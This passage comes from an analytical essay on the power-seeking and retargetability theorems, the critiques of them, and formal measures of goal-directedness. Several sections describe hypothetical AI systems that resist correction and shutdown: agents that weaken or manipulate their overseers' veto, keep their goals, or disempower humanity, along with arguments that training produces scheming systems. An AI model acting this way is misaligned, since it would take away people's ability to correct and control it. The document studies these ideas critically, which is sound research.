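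One reply is to choose the option sets differently, so that B contains the outcomes that require control over people. Turner has sketched such an argument. An AI system that controlled everything could arrange different parts of the universe independently, while one that had to work with others could arrange fewer of them. Suppose there are ten regions, each with two possible states. The agent can bring about 1,024 configurations with full control, but only 32 if it controls five regions and other people fix the rest. The remaining 992 contain 31 copies of those 32, so a maximiser needs full control to reach its favourite configuration in at least 31 out of 32 cases.

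This reply is right in its conclusion but relies heavily on the first premise, because it assumes that the agent's goal could depend on all ten regions in any way. An agent that only wants green tea in a region it already controls gains nothing from controlling the other nine. The count also assumes that taking control uses no resources and always succeeds, but an attempt might fail.

*The Veto Variable* gives another reply, which does not rely on counting goals. Suppose an agent regards its goal as settled, and the goal does not depend on the people who can override the agent. If an override would set back the goal, their power to override lowers the agent's expected success, so the agent has a reason to reduce that power. Even an agent that wants people to flourish may have this reason. It would not want to harm them, but it could influence its overseers so that they never used their veto.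 The paper concedes that the direction of an incentive is not enough to predict what an agent will do without knowing the incentive's size. Under certain conditions, the incentive also reverses for an agent that is unsure of its own objective, and the agent may then prefer to be corrected.

### What random desires would lead to

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants the first premise for the sake of argument and models a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. The average value we expect Sia to place on a world is the same for every possible world. She is as likely to value a world above that average as below it by any given amount, and how much she values one world is independent of how much she values the others.

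If Sia has two acts to choose from in a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases in other cases:

- **She tends to leave less to chance.** Suppose her values follow a normal distribution and each act leads to different worlds. If two acts have certain results and a third is an even gamble between two worlds, she chooses the gamble about 30 per cent of the time and each of the others about 35 per cent.
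- **She tends to keep her desires.** Suppose she can either choose between two prizes with her present desires or change her desires and then certainly take the first prize. If she may also care whether she changes, there are three possible endings, two of which involve keeping her desires. She keeps them two thirds of the time.
- **She tends to make choices that lead to further choices.** If a new prize is on offer each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, because only one of the many possible endings involves taking the first prize.

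The third bias is close to the one retargetability predicts. Pac-Man can reach one ending by going left and two by going right, so in Gallow's model he also goes right two thirds of the time. The mathematical results are consistent, and the dispute is about what they imply.

Gallow argues that a bias towards further choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by playing. If she is equally likely to follow each plan, she plays at the start ten times out of eleven and survives the whole game only 47 per cent of the time. It is also unclear whether eliminating people would leave her with more choices, since dealing with other agents creates many decisions. Gallow concludes that the three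 biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

The roulette example works because Sia may care about which plan she follows as well as how things end. If she cares only about whether she is alive at the end, and would rather be alive, she takes the safe option. Gallow defends the broader assumption by pointing out that real agents can care about which plan they follow. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to interrupt its calculation to disempower humanity. This is the earlier question of whether an agent's goal is about its actions or their outcomes.

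Gallow also warns that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. That is fair for small biases, but a large option set can make a choice very likely. With 100 prizes and independent values, Sia waits on the first day 99 per cent of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

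### Turner's own assessment

Turner has publicly questioned how people apply the theorems, not whether the proofs are correct. When NeurIPS accepted the 2022 paper, Turner wrote that the theory was still beautiful and that the results were informative about agents that choose plans by their outcomes, such as how many diamonds each plan produces. But Turner worried that publishing the paper would encourage misguided ideas about utility maximisation.

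Turner was harsher about the power-seeking work in the exchange with Krakovna, regretting the thousands of hours spent on it and admitting to sometimes fantasising about retracting one or both papers. Turner thought that talking about reward functions as goals makes readers worse at thinking about real trained systems. Turner also conceded to an early critic that it had been misguided to think about optimal policies at all, but maintained that the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan with their own utility function.

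By 2024 the criticism covered counting arguments in general. Turner's essay that year is mainly about one such argument, which claims that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against their developers, because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Turner considers this argument worthless as evidence, since a count of possible goals does not show which ones training will find. A footnote lists both power-seeking papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments".

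In these remarks, Turner rejects the first premise but does not dispute the theorems. Turner says the essay makes no case that alignment is easy, and it does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner remains worried about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large-scale projects, about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and about misuse by governments.

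## How the formal property compares with the informal idea of retargetable search

Alex Flint used the word "retargetability" before Turner and Tadepalli defined it formally. Informally, a system is retargetable if someone can give it a new target and it then pursues that target as capably as the old one. A system can meet either the informal or the formal definition without meeting the other.

### Flint's robot and Wentworth's search

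Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421, which Flint calls robustness.

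Retargetability is a separate feature, which a system has if a microscopic change can leave it an optimising system with a different set of targets. A robot that moves a vase to a certain spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers makes it take the vase elsewhere. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, because no microscopic change will generally make it roll to another place. Flint puts a tree in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once. In the square-root program, overwriting the guess tests robustness, while changing the constant 2 to 3 retargets the program to 1.73205.

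Turner's post on satisficers cites this definition but drops the word "microscopic". Turner only requires the change to be to a single parameter of the procedure. That parameter can be very large, since a reward function that gives a value to each of a million game screens counts as one parameter.

John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a practical use for retargetable search. It assumes that a trained network contains a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of something its developers want, such as what the user intends. Developers would locate both and rewire the search to aim at that concept. This would correct any unintended goal that training had given the system, but developers would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth expects that they would have to repeat the operation during training, while the search was still forming,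 and doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

The follow-up *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that serves that goal well. Its example is a colleague whose tasks included shipping books abroad by Christmas, calming neighbours after a party, and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

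### Four requirements

Together, the two accounts contain four requirements, and the formal definition imposes none of them in full.

| Requirement | Flint | Wentworth | Turner and Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many reachable targets | at least one other target | a broad range of goals | B becomes more probable than A |
| A small or local change | microscopic | rewiring one component | any permutation of the parameter |
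| Competence kept | the system still optimises | the plan does well by the new goal | not required |
| One search doing the work | not required | required | not required |

Competence may be the hardest to keep. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves and uses specialised rules to judge which of them are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to finishing with as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its rules for spotting winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would be little help. (The commenter's goal was actually the largest number of pawns the player ever has, which is always the eight it starts with.)

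Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper on optimal policies, makes a related objection in the same comment thread. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and would spend most of its computation proposing them. Suppose a planner proposes ten good routes to the office and picks the best. If we change only the criterion for picking, so that it favors getting to the beach, the planner will still choose one of the office routes, whichever ends nearest the beach.

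Wentworth replies that a general search can generate new rules of thumb for new goals. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the destination, which is a rough guide for any destination. Shah answers that a system trained for only one goal would probably acquire shortcuts specific to that goal. This seems right for Stockfish, but less so for a system trained on thousands of different tasks, because shortcuts for any one task would be little use for the rest.

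The requirement of a single search is hard even to state. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut notes that the definition seems to cover solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix. This method takes in a problem and returns the best answer, but it never proposes and evaluates a candidate, a step Sourbut considers essential to search. Turner suggests calling the process "general-purpose planning" instead. *Searching for Search* concludes that people do not really know what "search" is and have little idea which algorithms neural networks will learn.

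### Procedures that pass without being steerable

Flint's ball passes the formal test. Suppose the ball has a number from 1 to 6 painted on it, and this number is the parameter. Let B contain the outcome where the ball stops at the bottom of the valley, and A the outcome where it stops on the slope. The ball rolls to the bottom whatever its number, so no number makes A more likely than B, and the ball is vacuously *n*-fold retargetable for every *n*. The same is true of any procedure that always picks from B, and of the random chooser in the Pac-Man maze. If we swap the names of the two sets, the ball fails the test, but Flint's verdict stays the same.

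Excluding vacuous cases would not be enough to make the formal property match the informal idea. Suppose a lookup table takes the ghost under (10, 5, 0) and the cherry under the other five arrangements, including (10, 0, 5), where the cherry is the worst outcome. Each of the five non-identity permutations turns (10, 5, 0) into a different arrangement under which the table takes the cherry, so the table is 5-fold retargetable on this orbit, while the maximiser is only 2-fold retargetable.

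| Procedure | Arrangements that lead to the ghost | Largest *n* on this orbit | Arrangements in which it takes the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Minimiser | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Always the cherry | 0 | no limit | 2 |

In the last two rows, *n* rises as the parameter's influence on the choice falls. A large *n* means that few parameters favour A, but it is a poor measure of how well anyone can steer the procedure. The minimiser responds to its parameter in a regular way, so someone who knew how it worked could get any outcome from it by reversing the utilities, whereas nobody could get the apple from the lookup table.

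A lookup table can also reproduce the maximiser's choices exactly, by listing the best outcome for each of the six arrangements. The two then have the same choice probabilities at every parameter. The formal definition depends only on those probabilities, so either both procedures satisfy it or neither does. The same is true of any other definition based on those probabilities alone, so no such definition can capture whether a search produces the choices, which depends on the mechanism.

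Still, there are practical reasons not to expect a table. With 20 outcomes of different utility, a full table would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rows, while a maximiser needs only 19 comparisons. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis adds that agents in the real world keep meeting problems whose answers they could not have memorised.

It is less clear how strongly training favours compact solutions. Wentworth expects it to favour them because a policy that uses fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, which makes it easier for training to find. Ivan Vendrov objected in 2022 that models like GPT-3 should then be compressible to a tenth or a hundredth of their size, but in practice they lost much of their ability when roughly halved. Wentworth's point about generating new rules of thumb did, however, raise Vendrov's estimate of how likely networks were to learn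 search.

### Steerable agents that fail

Suppose a delivery robot can go to a charging dock or any of nine rooms. It always goes to the destination with the highest value, and its owner can send it to any destination by changing the values. Let A = {dock} and let B be the set of nine rooms. The robot is 9-fold retargetable from A to B, but not from B to A.

The argument that ruled out retargeting Pac-Man from fruit to ghost applies to any perfect maximiser that can reach every outcome. Suppose there are *d* outcomes, with *a* in A and *b* in B, where A and B do not overlap and *b* is larger than *a*. Take any utility function that gives each outcome a different value.

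1. Each outcome is best in (*d* − 1)! of the *d*! arrangements of those values. So *b*(*d* − 1)! arrangements favour B and *a*(*d* − 1)! favour A.
2. Retargeting from B to A would require one permutation that turns every arrangement favouring B into one favouring A.
3. A permutation never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so there would have to be at least *b*(*d* − 1)! arrangements favouring A.
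4. There are only *a*(*d* − 1)!, which is fewer.

For the robot, one permutation would have to map 3,265,920 arrangements one-to-one into a set of 362,880, which is impossible. More generally, a procedure can be retargetable in both directions only if, in every orbit, equal numbers of parameter settings favor each side.

Any single swap of values redirects the robot to the dock in only a small share of cases. For example, exchanging the values of the dock and the kitchen sends it to the dock only if it was going to the kitchen, which is true of one in nine of the arrangements that favour B. The owner can more easily give the dock the highest value, whatever the other values are. This overwrites the target and can turn many different settings into the same one, which a permutation cannot do.

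Changing the memory registers of Flint's robot and rewiring Wentworth's search are also examples of overwriting. If the formal definition allowed overwriting, the delivery robot would be retargetable in both directions, and the theorem would wrongly imply that most arrangements favour the dock. The proof requires distinct parameters to stay distinct when they are permuted, so the definition has to exclude overwriting, even though it is the most natural way to retarget something.

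The formal property also excludes raising a number, for the same reason. The Pac-Man maximiser that adds 6 to the ghost's utility fails the formal test because it takes the ghost in four of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. The agent is still easy to steer, since giving the cherry a utility of 100 makes it fetch the cherry. That change doesn't count because the test only allows rearrangements of the original three numbers.

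A harmless default can also make a capable planner fail the formal definition. Suppose the delivery robot stays at its dock when all ten destinations have the same value, and settles any other tie at random. It then favours A under every constant reward function. Permuting a constant function leaves it unchanged, so the robot is not retargetable from A to B on the set of all reward functions. Staying at the dock is more sensible than picking a destination at random when all ten are equal, but a second robot that does the latter meets the definition. The two robots behave identically whenever the owner prefers one destination to another.

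### Training processes and finished policies

The formal and informal ideas also often apply to different things. For trained agents, the formal property describes the training process, while Wentworth wants to redirect the finished policy. In Turner and Tadepalli's example of a learner with five slot-machine arms, the training process is 4-fold retargetable, but the finished policy might always pull arm 3. The policy takes no goal as input, so changing the reward function after training does not affect it.

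In a larger environment, the trained policy might be a table with one move for each state. Redirecting the agent to a new destination could require rewriting most of the rows, much as changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing all its cells. Developers could still get a different table by changing the reward and retraining.

Flint's definition applies to whole physical systems, so it can cover a computer that is training a network. Changing the few memory registers that store the reward function before training starts could lead the computer to produce a different policy. Wentworth's proposal is stricter because it requires a change to the network itself that works without retraining it for the new goal.

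The reverse is also possible. Suppose a system learns to drive by imitating taxi drivers who go wherever the passenger asks. Its training uses no reward function, so no one can redirect the training by changing the reward. But the trained policy takes a destination as input, so any passenger can redirect it.

Experiments on trained networks have partly achieved what Wentworth wanted. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that track where the cheese is in a network that steers a mouse towards cheese. Changing a single value in one of these channels often made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the area that corresponded to the change. This meets Flint's requirement of a small change, but it did not work for every location, and the mouse sometimes ignored the new target, as it sometimes ignores real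 cheese.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides better evidence of planning. Researchers studied an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles and read its plans from its internal state. When they altered that state, the agent formed and carried out a different plan, such as pushing a box to its target by an unnecessarily long route. The intervention changed the route but not the agent's aim of getting boxes to targets.

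In similar work on language models, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) copies the internal states of attention heads from one run of a model into another to steer it towards an intended sub-goal. Attention heads determine which parts of the text a model draws on. Replacing a head's query changes what information it searches for, and replacing its keys and values changes what it retrieves.

Users of language-model agents can already redirect them more easily by typing a different instruction. This is a small change that works for a great many tasks and usually leaves the agent's competence intact. In the comment thread, Wentworth points out that a general search would call itself repeatedly to solve subproblems, and that developers would need to retarget only the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others. An instruction may not reach that level, since it might set the agent's task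 without changing a broader aim the agent acquired in training.

If developers could replace that broader aim, the new target would be a parameter of the finished policy, and the theorem could apply to it directly. Most rearrangements of the target might then favour B, whichever reward function developers had used in training. So Wentworth hopes to use for alignment a feature that Turner and Tadepalli regard as a source of danger. The two views are compatible, because Wentworth's proposal works only if developers pick the target well. Wentworth says it would be "game over" if they aimed a superintelligence at not quite the right target.

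### Why the definition is so broad

Turner and Tadepalli present retargetability as a simple, broad criterion that is sufficient for a tendency towards B. The definition covers procedures nobody would call retargetable, such as the random chooser, Flint's ball and the lookup table that nearly always takes the cherry. This does not matter for their purpose, because most parameters favour B for these procedures too. Excluding them would bring the term closer to ordinary use, but would weaken the theorem by making it cover fewer cases.

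The same reasoning explains the cases that fail the definition. Most arrangements do not favour the dock over the nine rooms, so the definition must exclude retargetability from the rooms to the dock. The conclusion also fails for the robot with the sensible default, but only for constant reward functions. Each constant reward function is the only member of its orbit, and it favours the dock.

The informal idea implies the formal one. Suppose A contains one outcome and B contains the *k* others, no two outcomes have the same utility, and a procedure brings about the best outcome more than half the time. Swaps like those that redirect the slot-machine learner then redirect this procedure, so it is *k*-fold retargetable. This supports Turner and Tadepalli's inference that a learning algorithm that can train agents for many tasks is retargetable in the formal sense, as long as the algorithm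 can reach the outcomes in question.

The defence does not cover Turner and Tadepalli's claim that more impressive algorithms will be increasingly retargetable. In the example just given, raising the success rate from 51 to 99 per cent is a large gain in competence that anyone trying to direct the system would notice, but it leaves *n* at *k*. A procedure that always picks from B has no limit on *n*. Turner and Tadepalli's contrast between DQN and Go-Explore fits the formal definition, because DQN does not meet it and Go-Explore probably does. But once an algorithm meets the definition, becoming more capable need not raise *n*.

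The defence also does not support every causal reading of the theorem. The abstract describes retargetability as "sufficient to cause power-seeking tendencies". This is a fair description of the maximiser, where changing the utilities redirects the choice. But Flint's ball reaches the bottom of the valley because of gravity, and the random chooser usually takes a fruit because there are two fruits and one ghost. Nobody can redirect either of them, so the ability to be redirected cannot explain what they do, even though both satisfy the definition.

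Failing the formal test is not evidence of safety, even though Turner and Tadepalli list it among the situations in which their results are "not concerning or not applicable". For example, the theorem doesn't apply to the delivery robot with the sensible default if we allow every reward function. Yet given any ten different values for its destinations, the robot still leaves the dock in nine tenths of the ways to assign them.

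## Stronger definitions that come closer to the informal idea

Some procedures meet the formal definition even though nobody can steer them. Further conditions can exclude these procedures, and a small example shows how many rules each condition excludes. In the Pac-Man maze, the utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be arranged in six ways, and a rule assigns one of the three endings to each arrangement, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules. Under Turner and Tadepalli's definition, 656 of these rules are retargetable from ghost to fruit, because they choose the ghost in at most three of the six arrangements.

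### Adding conditions one at a time

The simplest fix is to require that at least one allowed parameter favours A, though this is ad hoc and not a published definition. The requirement excludes the random chooser, the procedure that always takes the cherry, Flint's ball, and the 64 rules that never take the ghost, which leaves 592 rules. The lookup table that takes the ghost under (10, 5, 0) and the cherry otherwise still qualifies.

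Coverage is a stronger condition. It requires that, for every outcome in a stated range, some allowed parameter makes the procedure choose that outcome with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.05. Control theorists call a similar property controllability, and several papers apply it to language models, with the prompt as the parameter. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to that sentence almost certainly within a limited number of steps. *GenCtrl* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is controllable on a set of outputs only if it can reach all of them from every starting state. It also derives statistical bounds for estimating that set from samples.

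Coverage excludes the lookup table because the table never takes the apple. It also excludes the number reader if that procedure chooses between the two fruits by tossing a coin, because then no number makes the cherry more than 50 per cent likely. This leaves 510 of the 592 rules.

Coverage allows someone to overwrite the parameter, so the delivery robot satisfies it in both directions. But coverage alone does not produce a tendency towards the larger set. Thirty of the original 729 rules reach all three endings and still take the ghost in four of the six arrangements. If coverage replaced the permutations in the definition, the theorem would fail for these rules.

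Coverage also doesn't require a rule to respond to the parameter consistently. A rule can reach every ending and still take the best one under (10, 5, 0) and the worst one under (5, 10, 0). Equivariance, which Turner and Tadepalli use to prove that many rules are retargetable, excludes this. Once we know which ending an equivariant rule takes under (10, 5, 0), we can work out its choice under the other five arrangements by relabelling the endings. Only three of the 510 rules are equivariant: one always takes the best ending, one the middle ending and one the worst.

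Equivariance is too weak on its own, because the random chooser is equivariant. It is also too strict for real systems. Suppose a robot reaches the kitchen in 99 per cent of attempts and the attic, up some stairs, in 95 per cent. Exchanging the values of the two rooms changes the robot's success rate, so it is not equivariant, yet its owner can plainly steer it. The robot that stays at its dock when all destinations have equal value is not equivariant either, since an equivariant robot would then have to choose each destination equally often.

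Requiring competence avoids both problems. Under every goal in a stated range, the procedure must do at least 1 − δ times as well as the best possible policy. For any δ below one half, this leaves only the rule that always takes the best ending. The robot with the stairs passes with δ = 0.05, even if a perfect robot would never fail.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) defines a version of this for agents that are still learning. Before each episode, an adversary picks a reward function and a starting state. It may fix these choices in advance or adapt them to what the agent has done so far. The agent's regret is the gap between the best achievable value and the value its policy achieves, summed over all episodes. An agent that has memorised answers only to common goals can do badly on this measure, because the adversary may pick other goals.

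| Condition added | Rules left |
|---|---|
| retargetable from ghost to fruit | 656 |
| some parameter favours the ghost | 592 |
| every ending reachable | 510 |
| equivariant | 3 |
| takes the best ending | 1 |

### Measuring the size of the change

Flint's requirement that the change be small needs a measure of size. One candidate, again ad hoc, is description length, the number of bits needed to specify the change to someone who already has the old parameter. Suppose a reward function gives a value to each of a million game screens. Naming two screens to swap takes about 39 bits, while specifying an arbitrary permutation takes about 18.5 million. A limit of 100 bits would therefore allow any single swap and exclude nearly all other permutations. However, the length depends on the coding, so a change that is short in one description of a system may be very long in another.

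*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) limits the length of the prompt instead. The test uses a dataset of starting texts, each with a desired output. A model is *k*-ε controllable if, for all but a fraction ε of these pairs, some prompt of at most *k* tokens produces the desired output. (Tokens are words or fragments of words.)

Limiting how much the parameter can change also limits how many outcomes a procedure can reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens and 10⁹⁴ outputs of twenty. If a language model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt gives only one output from a given starting text, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of the twenty-token outputs. Since short prompts cannot reach every longer output, a definition that limits the change has to specify which outcomes matter.

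A limit on size excludes almost nothing in the Pac-Man maze, because three bits are enough to specify any of the six arrangements or any of the number reader's six numbers. The table shows the results for each test case.

| Procedure | Some parameter favours A | Every ending reachable | Equivariant | Three bits can switch it between A and B | Takes the best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
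| Minimiser | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Random chooser | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Always the cherry | no | no | no | no | no |
| Number reader | yes | no | no | yes | does not apply |
| Lookup table with the ghost in one row | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Lookup table copied from the maximiser | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(The number reader is not equivariant under any scheme for matching numbers to relabelled outcomes. One number makes the ghost certain, so some other number would have to make the cherry certain, and none does.)

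### A search and a large enough table

The last row of the table matches the first in every column because the two procedures make the same choices. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an agent function, which turns everything the agent has perceived into an action, from the agent program that computes it. Conditions on inputs and outputs constrain only the function, and a lookup table can compute any function with finitely many possible inputs.

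Testing a policy on more goals does not by itself rule out a lookup table. *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* adds up a policy's success over all goals and starting states, and points out that in every finite environment some finite table performs arbitrarily well. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) objects that a table faced with a new type of goal can only interpolate naively. This is true of a table with no row for that goal, but a larger table could include one.

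We can work out how large it would have to be for a robot that can move in four directions on a floor of 100 squares. Each row of the robot's table stores a move in two bits.

| What the table must handle | Rows | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| one destination | 100 | 25 bytes |
| any of 100 destinations | 10,000 | 2.5 kilobytes |
| also 20 doors, each open or shut | 10 billion | 2.6 gigabytes |
| also 60 doors, each open or shut | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.9 billion terabytes |

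Adding destinations multiplies the size of the table, and each extra door doubles it. A program that searches outwards from the robot's square to the destination needs perhaps a kilobyte, plus a record for each square and door, and it handles every case in the table. A limit of one megabyte would exclude the two largest tables but allow the search. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same point about conversation. A table of replies could in principle pass for a person, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

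A procedure that meets a size limit still may not be a search. In a room without walls, a robot can reach any square by moving to the target's column and then to its row, without comparing plans. In a maze of corridors without loops, it can follow one wall and eventually pass through every square. Ruling out these shortcuts requires more varied environments and a time limit, and there may be other shortcuts that are still unknown. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* poses the general question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

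A definition could also require the system to have a particular internal structure. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions definitions that require a "goal-slot", a place in the system that holds the goal it optimises. This is close to what Wentworth wants to rewire, but someone would have to find the slot inside the network, and a network may not represent its goal so explicitly.

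### Changing the world instead of the goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects while its goal stayed the same. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

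Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that labels the decisions and goals in a causal model. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that they never switch between equally good policies without a reason.

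Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy it produces.

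Kenton and colleagues do not use Flint's idea of redirecting a system to find its decisions, because changing almost any variable in a causal model changes the outcome. Their own test excludes the random chooser and the procedure that always takes the cherry, because neither adapts to anything. It also excludes a copy of the maximiser's table that lists moves for only one maze, which would send Pac-Man the wrong way if the ghost and the fruits changed places. But there are only six ways to place three endings behind three exits, so a table with 6 × 6 = 36 rows would pass.

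### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from assuming it pursues a given utility function, compared with assuming it chooses at random. For a single decision among *k* options,

MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(choice) − log(1/*k*)].

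Here p_β is Boltzmann choice with weights e^(β × EU), and E is the average over the system's actual choices. The formula uses the β that best predicts those choices, so a system can get a positive score without being optimal. In a simpler version of the mouse example, without ice, a mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

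MacDermott and colleagues note that for a system that takes instructions, the utility function should depend on the instruction as well as the result. We can therefore score the Pac-Man procedures by the utilities they are given, averaged over the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0:

| Procedure | MEG |
|---|---|
| Maximiser, or a table copied from it | 1.10 |
| Minimiser | 1.10 |
| Lookup table with the ghost in one row | 0.02 |
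| Random chooser | 0 |
| Always the cherry | 0 |

This score separates the steerable procedures from the others far better than *n* does. The lookup table has a larger *n* than the maximiser, but its score is close to zero. The minimiser gets the maximum score because a negative β predicts its choices perfectly. For anyone who wants to distinguish it from the maximiser, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

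MEG is also low when an agent achieves a goal that almost any choice would achieve. Suppose 999,999 of a million endings require Pac-Man to survive the first move, and an agent picks one of those at random. Its MEG for the goal of surviving is about 0.000001, because an agent that picked at random from all the endings would almost always survive too. So when B contains nearly everything, the fact that a procedure usually ends up in B is weak evidence that it aims at B.

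The MEG score depends on which utility functions are allowed. If they can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MEG also covers only situations in which the system was observed, so a goal that predicts its behaviour there may not predict it elsewhere. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this definition and attempts to find goals inside networks, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. That conclusion seems too strong here, because the goal is an explicit input that determines which utility function to test, but it is more persuasive when an observer has to guess the goal.

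### When competence requires a world model

Behaviour can still reveal something about what a system contains. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at enough goals must encode the probabilities of its actions' effects on the world. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the environment's current state, can get from any state to any other, and does not randomise.

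A goal in their framework is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to *n* with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *n* is greater than 1 and δ is less than 1, anyone who can query the policy can estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

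√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 51, this is about 0.11. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9) gives similar accuracy if its goals can be 501 steps deep.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a hatch with probability 0.7. The agent must press it ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, the hatch opening at most *r* times or more than *r* times. For *r* = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so a perfect agent bets on more. For *r* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it switches to the other bet, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

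The depth of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that if every goal concerns only the state right after the agent's first action, even a perfect agent's policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The Pac-Man maximiser is much like this agent, since it makes a single choice among three endings.

The researchers trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

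*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin on every bet and still achieve at least half of the best success rate, so it would pass the competence test even though its choices carried no information.

Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough. For agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternatives suffice, and the number of goals the proof uses grows only in proportion to their depth. By contrast, with just five states and two actions, there are about 9.4 million sequences of two sub-goals. A goal may offer any set of these as alternatives, so the number of possible goals has about 2.8 million digits, too many for any table to have a row for each.

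An agent can have a world model without using it to search. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a table that lists the right first action for each bet about the hatch encodes the probability 0.7 as well as a planner does, and an outsider can extract it in the same way. But an agent that uses the table only looks up its actions.

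Cifuentes's proof for agents that cannot fully observe their environment is an even clearer example. The optimal policy in that proof works out which bet is more likely to succeed, takes the corresponding first action, and then moves at random for the rest of the episode. Random movement is enough because the goals have no deadline and the agent eventually reaches every state it needs. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.
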